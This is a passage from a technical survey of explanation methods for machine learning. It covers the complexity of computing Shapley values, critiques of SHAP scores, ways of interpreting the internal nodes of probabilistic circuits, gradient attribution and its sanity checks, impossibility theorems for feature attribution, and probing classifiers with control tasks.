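Shapley values are easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and ensembles that add up the outputs of trees, if the features are independent. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) shows that they are also easy to compute for deterministic and decomposable Boolean circuits. The problem is #P-hard for logistic regression and naive Bayes classifiers, because even their average output over coin-flip features is #P-hard to compute. A probabilistic circuit can represent naive Bayes, so assuming independence can make the terms of the Shapley value hard to compute for a circuit's own classifier, even though the conditional terms are easy to compute.

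The shortcut fails when features depend on each other. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that conditional Shapley values are NP-hard for a naive Bayes distribution, even when the model being explained returns the value of one feature, X0. They again use number partitioning, with one yes/no feature for each number. They choose the probabilities so that X0 is almost certainly 1 if the numbers in the known set add up to more than half of the total, and almost certainly 0 otherwise.

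Each set has the same weight in the Shapley formula as its complement, so the two can be considered as a pair. Normally the numbers in one set add up to more than half the total and those in the other do not, so the two sets' probabilities add up to about 1. If both sets have the same sum, neither exceeds half, and their probabilities add up to about 0. The Shapley value of X0 therefore depends on whether the numbers can be divided equally. It is almost exactly 1/2 for 4, 1 and 1, which cannot be divided equally, and about 7/12 for 3, 2 and 1, which can.

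Every term in this example is a conditional that is easy to compute, so the difficulty comes entirely from the sum over subsets. A small circuit can represent the distribution, so Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that the problem is NP-hard for decomposable circuits in general. Requiring the circuit to be deterministic and structured-decomposable would not help, because splitting on X0 gives it both properties.

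Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing Shapley values is still #P-hard when the distribution is a dataset, even though a program can average any model's output over the dataset in one pass. TreeSHAP does not always compute exact conditional values for trees, although Lundberg and colleagues had claimed that it does so in polynomial time. In a counterexample with six records, three have X2=0. Two of those have X1=0 and one has X1=1, so the tree's two branches should have weights of 2/3 and 1/3 given X2=0. TreeSHAP gives each branch a weight of 1/2, its share of all six records.

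### Hidden Markov models and tensor networks

Interventional values can be much easier to compute. Marzouk and colleagues studied them for features that follow a hidden Markov model, in which each feature in a sequence depends on a hidden state. The loan circuit is a simple case, because an applicant's kind acts as a hidden state that never changes. In the table, "hard" means no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

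| Model being explained | Version | Independent features | Dataset | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, linear regression, summed tree ensembles | Interventional or baseline | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Decision trees, linear regression, summed tree ensembles | Conditional | Polynomial | Hard | Hard |
| Tree ensembles that vote | Interventional | Hard | Hard | Hard |
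| Neural networks with sigmoid units | Interventional | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Conditional terms are hard to add up because each one divides by the probability of the known features, which is different for every subset. Interventional terms have no such division, so a program can go through the features in order and, for each one, add up the case where it is known and the case where it is random. It only has to keep track of the hidden state, the state of the model being explained, and the number of known features so far, which determines the weight. A lender with a decision tree could therefore compute exact interventional values without assuming that group and income are independent.

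Even the baseline version is NP-hard for forests that decide by majority vote. To prove this, Marzouk and colleagues turn a logical formula with m clauses into a forest. For each clause, one tree votes yes if the clause is true and an extra feature is 1. Another m − 1 trees always vote no, so a yes majority requires every clause to be true and the extra feature to be 1. If the record being explained is all 1s and the reference record is all 0s, each subset of the other features corresponds to one assignment of true or false to the formula's variables. The extra feature has a positive contribution exactly when some assignment makes the formula true, so computing that contribution would determine whether the formula can be satisfied, which is an NP-complete problem.

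Tensor networks extend the positive results to a larger class of models. A tensor network represents a huge table by joining many small ones, and in a tensor train the small tables form a chain. The cybersecurity model of Aizpurua, Palmer and Orús had a similar form. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) gives an exact algorithm for interventional values on any tensor network. Computing these values is #P-hard in general but takes polynomial time if both the model and the feature distribution are tensor trains.

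For each feature, the algorithm adds a small table that passes on either the applicant's value or a random one, and another chain tracks the Shapley weights. The calculation is then the product of a sequence of matrices. Many processors can multiply neighbouring pairs at the same time, so 1,000 features take about 10 rounds instead of 999 successive multiplications. Decision trees, summed tree ensembles and linear models can be rewritten as tensor trains, so the same method works for them.

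The algorithm also applies to some neural networks. In a binarized network, all weights and activations are +1 or −1, and each unit switches on if at least R of its inputs have the right sign. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz convert such a network into a tensor train in time proportional to R^W times a polynomial in the depth and the number of inputs, where W is the number of units in a layer. If R is 10, R^W is 100,000 for layers of 5 units but 10^50 for layers of 50. Deep networks are therefore tractable if they are narrow, but a wide network can be intractable even with one hidden layer. Most neural networks in use are not binarized and are far too wide for this method. Without binarization, computing exact Shapley values is #P-hard even for a single sigmoid unit, which is a logistic regression.

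### Sampling instead

People who explain ordinary neural networks therefore use approximations. A method by Castro, Gómez and Tejada draws random orders of the features and averages each feature's contribution over them. If the output is a probability, each contribution lies between −1 and 1, so 10,000 orders give a standard error of at most 0.01 for any number of features, provided each contribution is computed exactly. KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation, has no formal guarantees.

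Sampling makes the hardness results less worrying in practice. With 20 numbers that can be split into two sets with equal sums in only one way, ten in each set, the partitioning proof depends on a difference of about 1 in 3.9 million in the Shapley value, which is too small to matter to a lender. But sampling may not reveal even the sign of a very small contribution, and *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* includes proofs that efficient approximation is sometimes impossible.

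Even when one samples the orders, a circuit computes each conditional term exactly, so the only error comes from the choice of orders. For an ordinary neural network, one must also estimate each term from sampled records, and conditional values require a separate model of the features.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the SHAP program's estimates with exact Shapley values. They used six datasets with up to 10 yes/no features and classifiers converted into Boolean circuits. The program ranked all the features in the right order for only 113 of 3,200 inputs, or 3.5%. Requiring the whole ranking to be right is a severe test, because 10 features form 45 pairs and a tiny error can reverse a pair with almost equal contributions. For 70% of the inputs, the program put at most eight pairs in the wrong order.

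### Irrelevant features with high scores

Huang and Marques-Silva also object to the exact values. They call a feature relevant to a decision if at least one sufficient reason contains it, and irrelevant otherwise. One of their examples is a classifier that returns x2 if x1 is 1 and returns x3 if x1 is 0. For the input x1=1, x2=0, x3=1, the output is 0, and the only sufficient reason is x1=1 and x2=0. So x3 is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 1/8 if all inputs are equally likely. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for Boolean functions with any number of variables, irrelevant features can score higher than relevant ones.

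*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes/no features, A and B. The output is 1 whenever A is 1. If A is 0, the output is −0.5 when B is 0 and 1.5 when B is 1. When both features are 1, A alone guarantees the output, so changing B has no effect. But if all inputs are equally likely, the Shapley value is 0 for A and 0.25 for B. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the objection to other regression models. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a case where the output changes continuously with the features.

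These scores are correct by the definition. The average output is 0.75. Learning that A is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if B is unknown, but lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if B is known, and the two changes cancel out. Learning that B is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25 if A is unknown and has no effect otherwise. A person could misread A's score of 0 to mean that A does not matter, when only a change in A could have altered this output.

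Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP that cites its contribution to discoveries in leading journals and the more than 34,000 citations of Lundberg and Lee's paper. They reply that popularity cannot show that a method is rigorous, and they want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of work that relied on SHAP. The discoveries are some evidence that SHAP scores can be useful, but they do not help a user recognize a misleading score. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz acknowledge the criticisms and say that they study SHAP because it is widely used, not to defend its foundations.

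The critics have since narrowed their objection. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the usual value function, not to Shapley values themselves. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) likewise keeps the Shapley formula and changes the value function. In the version that Létoffé and colleagues describe, v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. A then scores 1 and B scores 0, and in general a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on how much each fact in a database contributes to a query's answer, suggests other measures derived from Shapley values as possible remedies.

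The corrected scores lose some information because they do not depend on how likely each combination of features is. The loan applicant's group and income each score 1/2 whether the threshold is 0.6, where both are needed, or 0.5, where either is enough. These equal scores do not show that a high income makes approval more likely than membership of group 1 does.

Huang and Marques-Silva point out that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for deterministic, decomposable Boolean circuits. Computing a score that is 0 only for irrelevant features would answer that question, so no polynomial-time method can compute such a score exactly on these circuits unless P = NP. Standard Shapley values, however, can be computed in polynomial time on the same circuits when features are independent.

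Létoffé and colleagues therefore estimate the corrected scores by sampling orders of the features, and they use only a sample of the model's behaviour to check whether a set of features guarantees the prediction. They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using an overlap measure from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0 on handwritten digits but 0.84 on measurements of iris flowers, so their conclusion of "essentially no correlation" is too strong. Low overlap shows only that the two scores measure different things, which their definitions already imply.

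With only a few features, a lender with a circuit can avoid part of this dispute by reporting the expected predictions themselves. In the example with A and B, the values 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1 show that A's score of 0 comes from two effects that cancel out. With 20 features there would be over a million such values, and the lender would have to choose which to report.

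## Reading the internal parts of a circuit

The queries so far all concern variables in the lender's records. A person might also want to know what each node and weight in the circuit stands for. Input nodes are easy to interpret because each one gives the distribution of a named column in the data. A product node is not much harder, since it means that certain columns are independent among some of the applicants. But the sum nodes above it determine which applicants those are, and the records do not show which branch of a sum node an applicant belongs to.

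### Sum nodes as unseen choices

One can read a sum node as an unobserved random choice. A latent variable, such as the applicant's kind in the loan circuit, picks one of the node's inputs, and each input's weight is the probability of picking it. *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) describes how this reading lets a program draw random records. The program starts at the root, picks one input at each sum node according to the weights, follows all the inputs of each product node, and draws values from the input nodes it reaches. For the lender, this produces an imaginary applicant and that applicant's kind.

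The circuit also gives the posterior probability of each kind, which is its probability given an applicant's record. For the record 111 (an approved high earner in group 1), kind A contributes 0.3024 of the total probability of 0.3048, so its posterior is 0.3024 / 0.3048 = 0.992. The posterior of kind A is 0.591 for an approved low earner outside group 1 and 0.018 for a refused one. The circuit computes these posteriors exactly, but nothing in the model indicates what kind A stands for. It could be people with secure jobs, customers of a lenient branch, or a grouping that happened to fit the frequencies.

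Peharz, Gens and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *On the Latent Variable Interpretation in Sum-Product Networks* that circuits with several levels of sum nodes need more care. Suppose that the loan circuit divides kind A into two subtypes but not kind B. Poon and Domingos's original account of sum-product networks did not specify the probability of each subtype for an applicant of kind B. Adding the subtype to the circuit as a variable also puts it in the scope of A but not of B, so the root is no longer smooth.

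Peharz and colleagues correct this by adding a "twin" sum node to B's branch, which gives the subtype a distribution there, such as 50/50. The twin outputs 1 whenever the subtype is summed out, so the probabilities of the records stay the same. Each weight in the original circuit is then the conditional probability of one choice, given that the choices above it lead to that node.

The posterior also has a general formula. Let R be the value of the root for a given record, S the value of some sum node, and C_k the value of its k-th input, with weight w_k. The probability that the choices above lead to this node and that it then picks input k is

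(∂R/∂S) · w_k · C_k / R.

The derivative is the rate at which the root's value changes with the node's value. A single backward pass, like the one used to train neural networks, computes it for every node. The derivative at the root is 1, so the formula gives 0.6 × 0.504 / 0.3048 = 0.992 again. Poon and Domingos had left out C_k. Without it, the loan circuit would give kind A a posterior of 0.6 for every record, and a learning program that used these posteriors would never change the weights. Peharz and colleagues used the corrected formula in 8,652 training runs on 103 image datasets, and the fit to the training data never got worse between steps, apart from rounding errors.

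The choice of distribution for the twin can change which explanation seems most probable. Suppose the two subtypes of A are identical and each has a weight of 0.5, so the split changes nothing about the applicants. Before the split, the shortcut that replaces sums with maxima returned the record 111, with 0.3024 for A against 0.2016 for B. The split halves A's figure to 0.1512, so the shortcut now returns 000. A 50/50 twin would halve B's figure as well and restore the original answer. Peharz and colleagues call the shortcut's preference for branches with fewer sum nodes a low-depth bias.

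Circuits with different internal parts can therefore represent the same distribution. The circuits with and without subtypes assign the same probability to every record, and so does the deterministic 18-edge circuit. Each graph shows only one way of computing the distribution, and a reader could draw different conclusions about the applicants from another.

### Looking at what a node represents

Most nodes in a learned circuit cover only some of the variables, so one can try to find out what each node represents. *Visualizing and understanding Sum-Product Networks* (Vergari, Di Mauro and Esposito, 2018) did this for images. It first rewrote the circuit as a layered neural network. A layer of sum nodes multiplies the probabilities it receives by a matrix of weights and takes logarithms. A layer of product nodes uses a matrix of 0s and 1s to select which logarithms to add, then takes exponentials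 of the sums. For the loan circuit, the product layer's matrix has two rows and six columns, with three 1s in each row, and the sum layer's matrix is the single row (0.6, 0.4).

Unlike the units of an ordinary neural network, each node in a circuit has a scope and outputs a probability. Vergari and colleagues used the size of a node's scope to judge how abstract its features were. They found that depth, which researchers often assume corresponds to abstraction in neural networks, was a poor guide in their circuits because nodes at the same depth could cover very different numbers of pixels. At least 80% of the nodes covered only one to three pixels.

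To visualize a unit in a neural network, researchers often search for the input that activates it most, which is slow and may not succeed. For a circuit node, the equivalent is the most probable combination of values for the variables in its scope. Vergari and colleagues found these combinations with the max shortcut, which was only approximate because their circuits were not deterministic. They picked nine nodes at random from each of three ranges of scope size, for circuits trained on handwritten letters, silhouettes of objects, and handwritten digits. Small scopes gave blobs of pixels, medium ones gave parts of outlines, and large ones gave almost complete images. The learning program had no information about which pixels were neighbours, so the connected shapes came from patterns in the data.

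These pictures are easier to interpret than a list of weights, but each shows only the peak of a distribution. Applying the same method to the root of the loan circuit would show the record 111, which describes 30% of applicants, and leave out the refusals. Vergari and colleagues also judged for themselves whether the shapes were recognizable, without asking other people to identify them.

They then tested whether the nodes' outputs were useful as features. They trained circuits on five image datasets without the class labels, recorded the outputs of the sum and product nodes for each image, and trained a linear classifier to predict the class from these outputs. The table gives its accuracy in per cent. The "circuit" column shows the best of three circuits, and the last three columns use only some of the nodes in the largest one. The features used for comparison came from four kinds of neural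 network: restricted Boltzmann machines, deep belief networks, and two types of autoencoder.

| Dataset | Raw pixels | Circuit | Best rival | Small scopes | Medium scopes | Large scopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 69.3 | 97.8 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 98.5 | 93.9 |
| Convex shapes | 53.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 70.5 | 77.2 | 83.3 |
| Letters | 75.6 | 90.0 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 89.3 | 88.2 |
| Silhouettes | 62.7 | 66.6 | 69.6 | 63.4 | 66.2 | 66.1 |
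| Digits | 90.6 | 97.7 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.4 | 97.4 |

The circuits did better than the neural networks on every dataset except silhouettes. On digits, this may be partly because the largest circuit supplied 31,420 features, compared with 5,000 for the largest Boltzmann machine. But on rectangles, the best circuit used only 490. The circuits' features were also more accurate than one autoencoder's on all five datasets, even though that autoencoder modelled the images better. Vergari and colleagues attribute the difference to the way the circuits divide an image into parts.

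High accuracy shows that the nodes carry information about the class, but a person may still be unable to tell what any of them means. The Boltzmann machines' features were almost as accurate, yet their units have no scopes to help a reader interpret them.

### Replacing latent variables with conditions on the data

Karanam, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models*, try to describe a circuit without mentioning latent variables. They focus on context-specific independence, where variables are independent in one context but not necessarily in others. In the loan circuit, group, income and approval are independent within kind A, but the lender cannot see who belongs to kind A. The ExSPN algorithm replaces such contexts with conditions on observed variables.

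The algorithm has five steps. It first converts the circuit to a standard form, which can be as large as the square of the original size. It then assigns each training record to a branch at every sum node by choosing the input with the largest weighted value. The third step removes the sum nodes and links the product nodes into a tree. Each node in the tree lists its variables and shows which groups of them are independent. The fourth step trains a small classifier for each link in the tree to predict which records belong to that branch, and labels the link with the features that most affect the classifier's predictions. An optional fifth step deletes branches with too few records.

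Karanam and colleagues illustrate this with three yes/no variables, Write, Study and Pass. The circuit's root is a sum node with two product nodes below it. The first product node treats all three variables as independent, and according to a decision tree, its records are mainly those where Write is false. ExSPN therefore reports that studying and passing are independent for people who do not write. The second treats Write as independent of the other two variables but keeps Study and Pass together, so studying and passing may be related among people who do write. This makes sense if Write means sitting an exam, since people who don't sit the exam can't pass it, whether or not they studied.

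The loan circuit shows how ExSPN can introduce errors. Five of the eight records are more likely under kind A, and the other three under kind B. Assigning every applicant to the likelier kind would be right for 91.2% of them, so the second step already introduces errors. The best single condition for predicting the assignment is whether the lender approved the loan, which agrees with it for 94.5% of applicants. If the tree used this condition as the label, it would represent group and income as independent among refused applicants. If they were independent, 10.1% of refused applicants would be high earners in group 1, but the circuit's figure is 13.1%. Group and income are exactly independent within each latent kind, but only approximately independent within the sets of applicants that the lender can observe.

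Karanam and colleagues ran ExSPN on 11 datasets, using decision trees with at most two levels to find the labels. They kept only the rules whose labels had precision and recall of at least 0.7 and whose contexts covered enough records. For comparison, they ran a standard program that finds association rules, which state that certain values tend to occur together.

| Dataset | Variables | ExSPN rules | Rules kept | Average conditions per kept rule | Association rules |
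|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 23 | 39 | 14 | 4.79 | 10,704 |
| Plants | 70 | 342 | 23 | 6.22 | 1,043 |
| Abalone | 9 | 194 | 4 | 4.25 | 730 |
| Adult | 15 | 263 | 19 | 7.37 | 917 |
| Yeast | 9 | 181 | 10 | 7.90 | 50 |
| Pregnancy study | 8 | 104 | 31 | 6.55 | 21 |

A person could read the rules that remain, although a rule with seven or eight conditions is hard to keep in mind. Most datasets yield far fewer of these rules than association rules, but the number of association rules depends on thresholds the researchers chose. In the pregnancy study, the association rules were fewer and much shorter, with 1.29 conditions on average.

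The filtering also discards most of the circuit. On the abalone data, it kept only 4 of 194 rules, so a reader would learn almost nothing about the other 190 product nodes. A precision of 0.7 means that up to 30% of the records that match a label may belong to a different branch. Karanam and colleagues prove that the circuit's structure can be rebuilt from the full tree, but the rebuilding does not use the labels, so the proof does not show that the labels are accurate. The results also depend on when the algorithm assigns the records. The table uses assignments made during training, but when Karanam and colleagues inferred them from the finished circuit, the number of rules kept fell from 19 to 12 for Adult and rose from 4 to 8 for abalone.

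They also tested ExSPN on data from three small Bayesian networks, where the true independences are known. It was right about 10 of 12 independences in a network about burglaries and earthquakes, 10 of 12 in one about cancer, and 22 of 25 in one about lung disease. A program that always answered "independent" would have got the same scores on the first two networks. In the first, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm, which may lead two neighbours to call. ExSPN reported that all six pairs of the other four variables were independent once the state of the alarm was known, and five of the six pairs are.

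The pair it got wrong was burglary and earthquake. If the alarm is ringing, learning of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. An investigator who trusted the extracted rule would ignore this. The test compares the rules with the original network rather than with the circuit, so it does not show whether the circuit failed to learn the dependence or ExSPN lost it.

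The clinical data, with 8,832 training records, came from a study of women in their first pregnancy. The tree first split the women by whether they had gestational diabetes. Body mass index was independent of the other variables among women without the condition, but depended on age, race and education among women with it. David Haas, a medical expert and co-author of the paper, confirmed these findings. The researchers did not test whether doctors outside the project could understand or use the tree.

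### Routes that a person can follow

ExSPN approximates the choices at sum nodes after training. A circuit could instead be built so that its choices are readable from the start. In a deterministic circuit, one can follow a complete record's path through the graph. In the 18-edge loan circuit, the record of a refused applicant in group 1 follows the branch for refusals, then the branch for group 1, and ends at a distribution of income. Each choice corresponds to a fact about the applicant, so the path contains no hidden choices.

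*Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (Sidheekh and Natarajan, 2026) extends this idea to continuous variables. Each sum node has a set of prototypes, which are points in the space of possible records, and sends each record to the branch with the nearest prototype. The regions around the prototypes are called Voronoi cells. A reader can then explain a route by saying that this applicant is more like prototype 1 than prototype 2.

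This makes the routes clearer but generally breaks exact inference. Suppose the lender records income and savings on the same scale, and a sum node has prototypes at (0, 1) and (1, 0). An applicant goes to the first branch if their savings exceed their income, which is easy to read. But summing out savings in that branch means adding up over all values above the applicant's income. Because that limit depends on income, the sum no longer splits into a separate sum for each variable, even if the two are independent within the branch. With many variables, integrating over such regions is #P-hard.

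Sidheekh and Natarajan offer two solutions. The first keeps the slanted boundaries and computes upper and lower bounds on the true answer by fitting one box inside each cell and another around it. The second divides the variables into the same groups as the product nodes do and chooses cells separately for each group. This restores exact marginals and conditionals, but the circuit can no longer use "savings exceed income" as a single condition and has to approximate the slanted boundary with combinations of separate conditions on income and on savings.

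They compared both versions with ordinary circuits on four tables of measurements, using the average log-likelihood of held-out records, where higher is better. For one type of circuit and a table with 6 variables, the ordinary circuit and the exact version both scored 0.55, while the version with slanted boundaries scored at least 5.10. On a table with 43 variables, the exact version scored −25.36, slightly better than the ordinary circuit's −25.43. The version with slanted boundaries scored somewhere between −26.46 and −8.95, a gap that makes the upper bound on a record's probability density about 40 million times the lower bound. The exact version therefore fitted about as well as an ordinary circuit, while the version with slanted boundaries sometimes fitted much better but gave up exact answers.

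The only evidence that people can read these routes comes from plots. On a two-dimensional dataset shaped like a pinwheel, the cells follow the arms, and a reader can see which branch handles which arm. With 43 variables there is no such picture, and each prototype is a list of up to 43 numbers. Sidheekh and Natarajan also mention measuring distances after a learned function has transformed the record. The prototype's coordinates would then no longer correspond to columns in the data, and the reader would have to interpret the learned function to understand the prototype.

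### The argument about labels

All of these methods are meant to connect a circuit's internal parts to something a person recognizes. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this is the whole problem of interpretability and that probabilistic models bring us no closer to solving it than neural networks do. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), he considers a well-known example by Judea Pearl, in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. Wentworth attributes much of the model's apparent clarity to the names of its variables, writing that "a whole bunch of work is being done by the labels".

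The calculations do not use the names, so replacing "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings would leave the numbers unchanged but make the model look far less interpretable. The same graph could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, and how these affect sleep. Wentworth argues that interpreting such a model properly would require removing the names and working out from scratch what each variable corresponds to in the world. That is the same task as finding out what a unit in a neural network responds to. He suggests it may be lucky that neural networks are ahead, because their unlabelled units don't give people a false sense of understanding.

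Those who replied accept much of this but dispute the conclusion. One commenter points out that a probabilistic model may need far fewer unlabelled parts than a neural network for the same task. It is clearly easier to interpret if it needs 5 parts and the neural network needs 5,000, but neither model is interpretable if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion.

Another reply is that researchers know from the start how a probabilistic model computes its answers. A large Bayesian network combines its parts by a known inference procedure, whereas a neural network can learn almost any procedure. If researchers discovered that a neural network was doing Bayesian inference on a large internal model, they would consider it major progress, even if they could not interpret that model. This knowledge is a strong point in favour of circuits, because researchers know the role of every sum and product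 and the conditions under which the answers are exact.

Other commenters distinguish between designing a model's parts and learning them. People can understand a model when they choose each part for a purpose, and some researchers limit their learning programs to models built from meaningful pieces, such as the strokes in a handwritten character. One participant doubts that this would work for a model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated. Several commenters agree that probabilistic models and neural networks differ only in degree once a program learns the parts from data.

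The loan circuit shows where Wentworth's argument applies and where it does not. If someone removed the names G, H and L, the lender could restore them by checking which column of the records supplies each input. If someone swapped the names of group and income, the circuit would appear to give 60% as the share of applicants with high incomes, but a count of the records would give 50%. The data can therefore contradict a wrong name for an observed variable. This benefits every query about observed variables, even when the sum nodes are hard to interpret.

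The name of a latent variable cannot be tested against the data in the same way. Calling kind A "reliable customers", or swapping the names A and B, would not change any marginal or conditional over the records. The lender can still accurately say that 80% of kind A are in group 1, 70% have high incomes and 90% got the loan. The kind shares 0.51 bits of mutual information with approval, but only about 0.18 with group or income, so "usually approved" would be a fair summary. "Reliable" would be a claim about repayment, which none of the three columns records. Determinism removes this difficulty when each choice depends on a named column, as in the 18-edge circuit.

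Even an observed variable represents only what its column records, which may differ from what its name suggests. A column called "reoffended" may record arrests, in which case a circuit trained on it would give exact probabilities of arrest, not of reoffending. In image data, each column is a pixel. A circuit can give the exact probability that a certain pixel is black, but it has no observed variable for whether the digit is a 3 unless someone has added that label as a column. Otherwise, a person must look for the concept among the unnamed nodes, much as they would in a neural network.

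## What explanation methods for neural networks reveal

An ordinary neural network has no nodes with known scopes, and it generally cannot return exact marginals. Explanation methods have to work with its inputs, weights, outputs and activations (the numbers its units compute). Gradient attribution scores the inputs. Probes and sparse autoencoders describe what the activations represent, and causal interventions change the activations and measure how the output responds.

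The loan circuit illustrates what such methods would ideally deliver. For the record 111, the gradient at product node A gave a posterior probability of 0.992 for kind A. Setting node A to zero gives the same number, since it lowers the root from 0.3048 to 0.0024, a fall of 99.2%. The gradient, the intervention and the probability agree because the root is linear in the node's value and its terms are probabilities. The internal units of most neural networks meet neither condition, so each method needs separate evidence that it works.

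### Gradient attribution

The gradient of a network's output gives, for each input, the rate at which the output would change if that input changed slightly. One backward pass computes all of these rates. For images, researchers usually display them as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the highest rates.

Suppose the lender's network gives an approval probability that rises by 0.02 for every £1,000 of income up to £40,000, then stays at 0.8. For an applicant who earns £50,000, the gradient is 0, because a slightly different income would not change the probability. Integrated Gradients, a popular alternative, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs. With a reference income of zero, the average is 0.016 per £1,000, so the score is 50 × 0.016 = 0.8. Both numbers are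 correct, but the gradient measures the effect of a small change in income, while Integrated Gradients measures the effect of the whole difference from zero.

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing trained weights with random ones, in one layer or in many, and comparing the maps before and after. A second test compared the original maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels. A map that hardly changes in either test cannot show what the network learned. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of the field, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM both failed because their maps depended on neither the weights nor the training data.

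*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) gives examples of such failures. One method's output still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized. Another method, which multiplies each gradient by the input, still showed a handwritten 3 when the network was trained on randomized data. Background pixels in these images are usually 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the gradient is, and the shape of the digit remains visible.

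Researchers still check explanation maps by randomizing a network's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that randomizing the weights of its image classifier changed the maps a great deal, and infers that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The test can detect a map that ignores the weights, but it doesn't support this inference, because a map that depends on the weights can still highlight the wrong pixels.

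### Impossibility theorems for attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether attribution scores can answer practical questions, such as whether a higher income would help an applicant. Their theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline distribution. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and the interventional version of SHAP have both properties. Conditional SHAP is complete, but it is not linear when features depend on each other, which is why it gave group a contribution of 0.019 in a rule that used only income.

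In one example of the problem, two networks use only income, the applicant earns £30,000, and the baseline is a single reference income of £10,000.

| Income | £10,000 (reference) | £25,000 | £30,000 (applicant) | £35,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval probability, network 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Approval probability, network 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Any complete method must give income a score of 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 in both networks. But a raise of £5,000 would help the applicant under network 1 and hurt them under network 2. Suppose someone who sees a score of 0.10 concludes with probability t that a raise would help. They are right about network 1 with probability t and about network 2 with probability 1 − t. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the person ignored the score and guessed. Adding separate functions of other features would not change this,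 because linearity keeps the score for income at 0.10.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a pair of models exists for any two behaviours a user might want to tell apart, under some further assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must put some probability outside the range of changes the user cares about. The family of possible models must include functions that behave in any chosen way within that range and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. The user must also have no information except the scores.

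*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contrasts these theorems with its own result that scores for single features cannot represent some very simple functions of correlated features. It recommends scoring groups of features instead. It also says that Bilodeau and colleagues assume complex functions, although two linear pieces outside the range are enough for their proof.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so trained networks could still behave better. For one simple family of curves, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear scores have the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test examples, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the results little better than chance in almost every case. Plain gradients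 and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because it is not complete. For small enough changes, the plain gradient can reliably show whether the output is sensitive to a feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. Suppose the user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to δ can change the output by ε, and the output changes at most L times as fast as the feature. For a single feature, n runs at random points detect such an effect with probability 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n and never give a false alarm. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs have a 92% chance of detecting it. If ten features change together, the user needs roughly 20,000 runs.

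Even an exact Shapley value does not show how a higher income would affect a decision. A lender with a circuit can find out by entering a higher income. For a low earner in group 1, this raises the approval probability from 0.58 to 0.847.

### Probes and control tasks

Researchers often train a probe to study a network's internal representations, which attribution scores don't describe. For example, they run a language model on sentences in which they know each word's part of speech, record the activations at each word, and train the probe, a small classifier, to predict the part of speech from the activations. High accuracy on new sentences suggests that the activations contain this information.

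A flexible probe may learn the task largely by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this with a control task, which gives random labels to the inputs, for example by assigning each distinct word a random part of speech. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural network probes and more selective.

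The control task relies on the assumption that the activations contain nothing that helps predict random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score for real parts of speech. By this measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, but another test indicated the opposite. One likely reason is that activations often identify the word, which is enough to look up its random label.

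Newer controls test whether a probe relies on a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on a language model's activations at different points in a written chain of reasoning. The probes predict whether patching (copying those activations into another run) will succeed. Patches from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1, the average margin was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

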